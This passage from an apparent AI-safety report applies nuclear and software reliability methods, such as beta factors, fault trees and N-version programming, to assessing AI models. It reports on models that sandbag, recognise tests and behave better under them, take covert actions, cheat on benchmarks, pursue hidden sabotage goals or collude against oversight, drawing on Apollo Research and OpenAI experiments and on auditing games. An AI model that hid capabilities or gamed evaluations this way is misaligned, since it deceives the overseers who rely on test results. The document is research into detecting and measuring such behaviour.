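| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a β of one in a thousand doubles the probability. The bottom row is the cautious limit that Rasmussen's team used in their check. In this model, a third identical unit often adds little protection. If failures were independent, it would lower the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. With β at 0.1, the probability stays at about 10⁻⁴ because a shared cause disables the third unit too, but halving β would roughly halve the probability.

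In nuclear practice, analysts estimate β by counting failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the failure reports that US plants file, pick out events in which several components failed from one cause, and enter them in a database that the NRC uses to estimate common-cause parameters. For example, if a type of pump has failed 100 times and ten of those failures happened in pairs with a common cause, β is 10/100, or 0.1. The estimate still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether two failures had the same cause.

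When an inspection finds a defect in one component, regulators raise both the failure probability for that component and the probability of a common-cause failure among identical components. The NRC says the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the defect's importance.

AI developers have no comparable record from which to estimate β. Reactors of similar design run for decades with thousands of interchangeable valves and pumps, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, along with some of the tests and safeguards around it. It is also unclear what should count as a twin. Two monitors built on the same model are obvious candidates, but even programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

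NASA was in a similar position in the 1970s. In a letter that the NRC printed with its replies, the agency endorsed fault trees but said it did not use their numerical part, because it flew few missions and changed the hardware between them. Congress's auditors wrote, in a report in the same collection, that confidence in a reliability prediction depends directly on how much the same or similar systems have been tested or used. They also mentioned a NASA system on which six redundant components had failed. If each component had, for illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of losing all six would be 10⁻¹⁸.

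Without a record, an assessor can still test a conclusion by varying β. If a safety argument holds when β is 0.001 but fails when it is 0.1, the argument depends on a value that nobody has measured.

### A small tree for a misaligned model

The following illustrative tree has severe harm by a misaligned model as its top event. It assumes that the developer would stop the model if either of two tests before release gave a warning.

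- Severe harm by a misaligned model (AND)
  - Able: the model has the capability to cause the harm
  - Attempts: the model tries to cause it when it has the chance
  - Not stopped (AND)
    - The capability test misses the danger (OR)
      - An ordinary flaw in the capability test, X₁
      - The model recognises that it is being tested and hides its ability, R
    - The alignment test misses the danger (OR)
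      - An ordinary flaw in the alignment test, X₂
      - The model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, R

The shared cause is R, evaluation awareness that leads the model to adjust its behaviour in both tests. R appears in two places in the tree but is one event. For simplicity, the tree leaves out the case where the model recognises only one of the tests.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being able to cause the harm, and a 10% chance of attempting it if able. For a model that is able and would attempt it, X₁, X₂ and R each have a probability of 5%, so each test misses the danger 9.75% of the time. Someone who draws R as two separate events will multiply 9.75% by itself and conclude that both tests fail only 0.95% of the time.

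The correct calculation simplifies "X₁ or R, and X₂ or R" to "R, or both X₁ and X₂". The probability that both tests fail is then 5% + 95% × 5% × 5%, or 5.2%. This raises the calculated chance of the top event from about 1 in 10,500 to about 1 in 1,900.

The cut sets show the same error without any numbers. Drawing R twice makes every route to harm seem to need four events (ability, an attempt and two unrelated test failures), but drawing it once shows a route that needs only ability, an attempt and the model recognising the tests.

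Adding a third test that R also defeats would lower the chance of missing the danger only from 5.2% to 5.0%. Adding a check that misses one dangerous model in ten, but fails independently of the other two, would lower it to about 0.5%. The developer would have to show that the new check fails for different reasons, because a misconfigured test environment, for instance, could invalidate checks that have nothing else in common.

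The tree also leaves out some links between events. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so "able" and "not stopped" may not be independent. If the probability of R is 20% among able models instead of 5%, the top event becomes about four times as likely, at roughly 1 in 500. The tree covers only harm by misaligned models. Misuse and plain malfunction would need their own branches, with an OR gate joining all three.

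### Using these methods for AI

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether the engineering study of common-mode and common-cause failures could help assess how strong AI guardrails are. They call it a common-mode failure when systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software, and a common-cause failure when one underlying problem, such as a flood, leads to several failures that need not look alike. The tree above fits the second description, because a single cause makes one test understate a model's ability and the other overstate its good behaviour. McDermid and colleagues also suggest that skill at AI research could be a common cause of other dangers, because a model that speeds up AI development could help produce dangerous abilities in several fields at once.

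Fault trees face a more basic difficulty when applied to AI. Conventional probabilistic risk assessment, which WASH-1400 established, assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, think this assumption fits large language models poorly. These models work in open-ended settings, the reasons for their outputs are opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Reactors are much easier to describe, yet Lewis's group had warned that even a reactor's fault tree can never be proved complete.

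Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as one alternative. A fault tree can show that one event appears in two places, but it cannot naturally show that greater ability makes test recognition somewhat more likely. A Bayesian network can, and it also lets an assessor update all its probabilities on new evidence. In the illustrative tree, suppose an auditor learns that the capability test missed a dangerous ability in a misaligned model. The probability that the model recognised the tests rises from 5% to 51%, and the probability that the alignment test also missed the danger rises from under 10% to 54%.

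A network of this size is easy to fill in with invented figures, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts have trouble giving well-calibrated estimates of the real conditional probabilities. A Bayesian network makes assumptions about dependence visible, which is useful when people disagree, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

Wisakanto and colleagues take a different approach in their framework for probabilistic risk assessment of AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances and the parts of society it could affect, considering how each could cause harm through competence or incompetence. They then trace routes to harm forward from the model's characteristics and backward from the possible damage. They assign risk levels in bands, rather than trying to derive exact probabilities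 from past failures, and write down their assumptions and uncertainties.

Bands suit the available evidence better than a figure like 5 × 10⁻⁵ would, but they do not remove the problem at the AND gate. If three inputs each have a band that spans a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of a thousand, even before allowing for dependence. The more immediate benefit is probably the systematic search, which makes it harder to miss a route the way the draft of WASH-1400 overlooked fire.

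Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) departs further from fault trees because it treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system, not of its separate parts. Barrett and colleagues, who apply STPA to loss of control over AI, describe accidents as cases where controls fail to keep a system within its limits. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out how those actions could arise, for example through bad feedback or a delay.

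This can reveal dangers that a list of broken parts would miss. Suppose an alignment test correctly detects a problem and the evaluators report it accurately, but the report reaches the release team a day after the model is released. Each part worked, but nobody stopped the model. A fault tree could include this as a basic event under "not stopped", but only if somebody had already thought of it.

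Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment. They have worked it out only for a simple arrangement with a single controller, not for groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training, and it gives no probability for the top event. An assessor could reasonably use STPA to look for routes to harm and a fault tree to check which of them share a cause, leaving the probabilities as ranges until there is a record of failures to estimate them from.

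## Redundant software and alignment techniques that fail together

Engineers can protect a reactor against a broken pump by adding a second pump, but adding a second copy of a program doesn't protect against bugs, because both copies have the same ones. In N-version programming, separate teams instead write several versions of a program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This can provide very high reliability only if independently written programs also fail independently. Engineers were already relying on the method by the mid-1980s, and the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps.

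### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out faults the versions had in common.

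Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from that of a trusted reference version. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000.

However, at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight of the 27 versions failed together on two of the inputs.

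About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. These common faults involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

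Voting still reduced failures substantially. Systems of three versions had an average failure rate of about 4 in 100,000, roughly 17 times lower than that of single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a particular system is reliable.

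### The dispute

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than the rigorous process they recommended, and that the programs were small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and the researchers had rarely found the same fault in two versions.

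In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran an experiment with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

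The critics were right that these were small programs written by students, but the same was broadly true of their own experiments. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one application and had never said that redundancy was useless. They opposed relying on a reliability figure calculated by assuming independence.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. They assume only that some inputs are harder than others.

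For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on that particular input is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance that both fail on a random input, average this over all inputs, giving more weight to those that come up more often:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that gives

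P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the average failure rate squared, which would be the chance of both failing if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input that might come up is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, one programmer in ten gets them wrong, and nobody fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, because when the first version fails, the input must be tricky, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. A beta factor of 0.1 would give the same result, even though the two programs share no components.

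Adding more versions of a program does not always help. If more than half of all programmers would handle a particular input incorrectly, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

In AI evaluations, the tests correspond to the redundant software versions and the models to their inputs, so a model that recognises tests can fool multiple evaluation teams even if they work entirely separately.

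### Deliberately different methods

If difficulty is the problem, one remedy is to make different things difficult for different teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

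P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. It is zero if difficulty under A is uncorrelated with difficulty under B, in which case multiplying is correct. It can also be negative. In the illustration above, suppose that method B's programmers fail on a different 1% of inputs from method A's. Each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000, but a version from A and a version from B never fail on the same input.

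It is much harder to show that a real pair of methods behaves like this. The correlation in Knight and Leveson's data was positive. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. The second method may also be so much worse than the first that using the first twice would be safer. With two-out-of-three voting, three versions from different methods can even do worse than three from the same method.

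The formula gives a reason to pair a test of an AI model's behaviour with an inspection of its internal workings rather than run two behavioural tests. Nobody knows the covariance, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Developers also use language models to grade and monitor other models. In both cases, it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

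Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. The two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% of the time in another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. Agreement was higher when the models shared a developer or base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, especially when both were accurate.

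*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause of the trend.

Some multiple-choice questions have one very tempting wrong option, so two models may agree partly because of the questions rather than any special similarity between the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with a baseline for the same question, estimated from all the other models' answers.

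Shared errors do the same damage to a majority vote whatever causes them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

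These results are only indirect evidence about oversight. A monitor that labels actions "safe" or "dangerous" can be wrong about a dangerous action in only one way, so two monitors that both misjudge it always agree. The relevant measure is how often both miss the same dangerous action, which exam questions don't test. Developers have also replaced most of the models in the two 2025 studies. Still, the trend with capability is a reason not to assume errors will become more independent as models improve.

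### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is legitimate. The case comes from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

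Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Protection can be lost only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then

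P(both channels fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step works because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so learning that B has a flaw somewhere is no evidence that today's demand is hard for A. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is, say, 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

The proof assumes that p_A and p_B are known, and in practice assessors are unsure of both. If they see A fail in testing, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood what the plant needs, and that should make them less confident in B as well. Averaged over their uncertainty, the bound is

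E[p_A × p_B] = E[p_A] × E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B)

so the covariance is back, this time in the assessors' beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for it is worry about something common to both channels, such as the requirements. They suggest giving that worry its own probability, C, and assuming that both channels are useless if it turns out to be justified. The bound is then approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates. For C they propose 1 in 100,000, borrowing from a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. With the figures above this doubles the bound, and no improvement to either channel can bring it below C.

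### Applying the argument to a misaligned model

AI developers might want to make a similar argument from the claims that a model is not misaligned at all and that it would fail if it tried to cause severe harm. No published work appears to have applied Littlewood and Rushby's result in this way.

The claim that the model is not misaligned corresponds to channel B because it is about the model as a whole, and the claim that it would fail if it tried corresponds to channel A because it depends on the occasion. Severe harm on a given occasion requires both that the model is misaligned and that an attempt would succeed. The pessimistic assumption here is that a misaligned model makes an attempt whenever it would succeed. For example, if the model has a 5% chance of being misaligned and an attempt would succeed on 1 occasion in 10,000, the chance of severe harm on any one occasion is at most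 1 in 200,000.

The comparison is weakest in assuming that the two failures are independent, which allowed their probabilities to be multiplied. A flaw in a reactor's backup does not make the main system fail, but a misaligned model might weaken the safeguards around it, or hide a skill so that its developer relaxes them. Learning that the model is misaligned would then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if every probability were known. The assessor would have to estimate the chance of success for a misaligned model, which a test on a cooperative model would not measure.

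The risk also depends on how many opportunities the model has to cause harm. A reactor may go months between demands on its protection system, while a popular AI model might have thousands of opportunities in a day. Over 100,000 independent opportunities, a misaligned model would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the total chance of harm would be close to the 5% chance that the model is misaligned. Over a long deployment, safety would therefore depend almost entirely on the model not being misaligned.

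Perfection is also hard to support with evidence. Littlewood and Rushby have in mind a channel simple enough for formal proofs and exhaustive analysis, and no large language model is that simple. But they count only critical failures as imperfections, so a model that cheats on a programming test could still be "perfect" if it would never try to cause severe harm. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". That might suit AI better, but someone would still have to show that the model's failures are rare enough.

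Even without these problems, doubt about the evaluation methods would create dependence. Suppose, for example, there is a 10% chance that a developer's methods are badly flawed.

| | Probability that the model is misaligned | Probability that an attempt would succeed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods sound (90% likely) | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Methods flawed (10% likely) | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Average | 5.8% | 5.9% | 2.0% |

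Multiplying the two averages gives 0.34%, about a sixth of the correct 2.0%. Littlewood and Rushby's more cautious treatment would set C at 10%, which would put the bound slightly above 10%. The developer could lower that bound far more by checking the methods than by collecting more results with them.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers also hope to align a model reliably by combining several imperfect techniques, a strategy known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

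Dung and Mai asked which techniques would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven conditions, or failure modes:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example by accepting a less capable model.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat oversight.
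- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

They then reasoned through all 49 combinations of technique and failure mode and marked each one as prone, not prone, or unclear. For example, they judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, is prone to the capability failure because people can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own ability. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory. The conference version of the paper appeared in July 2026.

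| Technique | How it works | Prone to | Unclear, or Dung and Mai's text and summary table disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | |
| RLAIF | As RLHF, but an AI does some or all of the rating, using written principles | Everything except cost | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Everything except cost | |
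| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI | A system explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
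| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Cost, generalisation | Deception, collusion |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current training, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and adding RLHF helps only with collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the common failures, but they are expensive, and companies in a race may not use them.

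Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering doesn't depend on AI systems refusing to collude, or on people being able to judge their arguments. In this comparison, the two share only the generalisation failure, to which every technique except Scientist AI is prone. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice or fits into current training.

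A table like this helps analysts find conditions that nothing in a planned combination protects against. It doesn't show how likely those conditions are, and "prone" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. Two techniques that share one likely failure mode could be more likely to fail together than two that share five rare ones. The number of shared failure modes also depends on how the analyst divides them up. Splitting deception into two kinds, for example, would make many techniques look more alike without changing the techniques.

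The failure modes may also be linked. A model that pretends to be aligned is probably more willing to collude with another AI. If so, the same model could defeat representation engineering through deception and debate through collusion, although the table lists the two weaknesses separately. Dung and Mai's favoured pair would then offer less protection than it seems to.

### When more layers are worth adding

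Even with a good estimate of the overlap, a developer with a limited budget has to choose between adding protections and strengthening existing ones. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that additional weak layers do little against an intelligent adversary, who can probe each layer for its weakest point and attack there. No number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state's best hackers. More layers also make the system harder to understand and add interactions that an attacker could exploit.

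A developer faces the same choice when it offers several separate arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic, for example, has offered three. For a superintelligent system, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step over many weaker ones. But OscarD admits that such arguments are hard to find and that even a strong one may contain an unforeseen flaw. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't treat layers as an excuse for weaker barriers, because even an excellent barrier needs a backup. That seems right when the backup takes few resources, but it doesn't settle how to divide limited resources.

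The beta-factor model gives a rough way to compare the options. Suppose the same money could buy one protection that fails 1% of the time or three that each fail 10% of the time. If the three failed independently, all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if more than about 9% of their failures had a common cause, the single protection would be the better choice.

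## When a model recognises a test

Adding more tests helps little if the model can recognise all of them. The result of each kind of test depends on an assumption about the other hazard. A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model tries, so a low score for hacking skill is reassuring only if the model has no tendency to hide that skill. A clean record in alignment tests predicts how the model will behave elsewhere only if it can't tell the tests from real use, or wouldn't change its behaviour if it could.

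*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance by a model. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research describes cases in which GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Taylor, Black and colleagues note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that developers could also cause underperformance by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. The capability score would then be too low even though the model has no aim of its own.

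*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that a model may behave worse in a test because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### The experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme (covertly pursue misaligned goals). They measured a simpler proxy, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Lying about finished work and sandbagging would both count.

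The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to read and reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and alert a person if it can't comply. The training used a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain something by secretly breaking a rule.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other people had built separately to cover different misbehaviour and different settings. None of them instructed the model to act covertly, but all of them made covert action useful for reaching some goal. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

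| Share of test runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 takes a covert action | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini takes a covert action | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| o3 mentions in its reasoning that this may be an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini mentions it | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, while open remarks about being in a test doubled for o3 and grew sixfold for o4-mini.

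To find out whether awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. It took more covert actions when they removed its remarks about evaluation and fewer when they inserted such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the tests. In one test, the researchers asked o3 to grade a record of its own sandbagging and told it that getting caught would prevent its release. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly guessed that the situation was an alignment test.

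The published rates limit how much of the improvement this could explain. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned evaluation would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the rate after training would have been at most 4.9% (0.4% + 4.5%), still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training. If both rates describe the same runs, awareness that the models put into words explains at most about a third of the fall for o3 and two thirds for o4-mini. This calculation does not limit the effect of awareness that the models left out of their reasoning.

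Results on ordinary conversations were less impressive. OpenAI has a separate evaluation built from chats that resemble real use, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. Training cut the deception rate by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two evaluations measure deception differently and says it doesn't fully understand the gap between their results. The model could be recognising elaborate scheming tests more easily than everyday chats, or the training could carry over poorly to everyday dishonesty.

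Before applying the training, the researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The model became more likely to act covertly, even in tasks unrelated to that goal. The training suppressed most of this behaviour, but further probing found cases where the model pursued the hidden goal. The researchers did not make the model resist the training, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, a model that does resist.

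Perhaps the most important result for joint hazards comes from an experimental model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning purely to improve its capabilities. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being in an evaluation rose from 2.0% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. If this is typical, ordinary work on capability makes alignment tests less informative, even when it leaves the model's inclinations unchanged.

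### How awareness changes with size and generation

Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and checking how well it separates test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real-use prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

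Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found that the signal of evaluation awareness grew with model size along a power law, and they proposed using this trend to forecast awareness in larger models. But they excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected that those models had seen test material in training.

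Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis and tested more sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. Two checks found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test questions. A single scaling law for all model families therefore looks doubtful.

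Probes also detect information that a model may not use. The smallest Llama model Manek tested had the strongest internal signal of all, 0.87, but when asked directly, it distinguished tests from real use no better than chance. It also failed to give a usable answer 40% of the time.

The evidence on newer generations of leading models is more consistent. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

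| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison is a small Haiku and its newest is a large Opus, so size may account for part of that rise. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model because using one fixed set for all models can understate a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's whole improvement. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. A model that sandbagged on these questions would seem less aware than it is.

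Later models appear to continue the trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

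### When awareness changes little

A model can recognise a test and still behave the same. Apollo Research saw models take the misaligned action after correctly guessing what an evaluation was for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and changing behaviour are only weakly linked in open models, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in only one model.

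Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) provide the broadest evidence, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites their study as a main counterexample. The researchers inserted or removed remarks about evaluation in the reasoning of eight open models, then compared the answers on benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. Most changes were tiny. Even when the models raised the possibility of a test on their own, the answers shifted by no more than 3.7 percentage points on average, and answers to the alignment questions hardly changed.

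The result for o3 was different, but Apollo Research had chosen situations that tempted o3 to misbehave. The eight open models rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers in the first place, so awareness had little bad behaviour to suppress. On a different safety benchmark, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that awareness made one open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports.

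Editing a model's reasoning may also miss part of the effect of test awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in situations that looked like tests. After they removed every detectable remark about evaluation from the reasoning, one model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in those situations, and a smaller model used it 65 percentage points more often. The researchers trained this difference in on purpose, so the result shows that behaviour can depend on unspoken awareness but doesn't show that this is common.

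Models may also differ too much for a general answer to exist. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two successive Anthropic models that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the message and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a finding that awareness makes no difference in one model may not apply to the next release.

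### Looking for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues set up a game between two teams to test whether auditors could catch sandbagging. The red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret password, which the organisers could use to confirm that these models could do better. The other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

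The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal activity. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but they also produced false alarms.

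Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a model on one correct solution from the same test restored every sandbagger's full performance. Examples from other tests did not have this effect. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need proof that it deliberately hid a skill, because the score after training is the one that matters. For a joint assessment, however, that proof would be valuable. Deliberately hiding a dangerous skill would be strong evidence of a propensity hazard, and the training raises the score without showing why it was low.

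The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which may have made the underperformance harder to spot than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into. But Taylor and colleagues warn that training may restore performance more easily in models with a password than in models that sandbag for goals of their own. The game used one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same base model, which is too little to estimate a detection rate.

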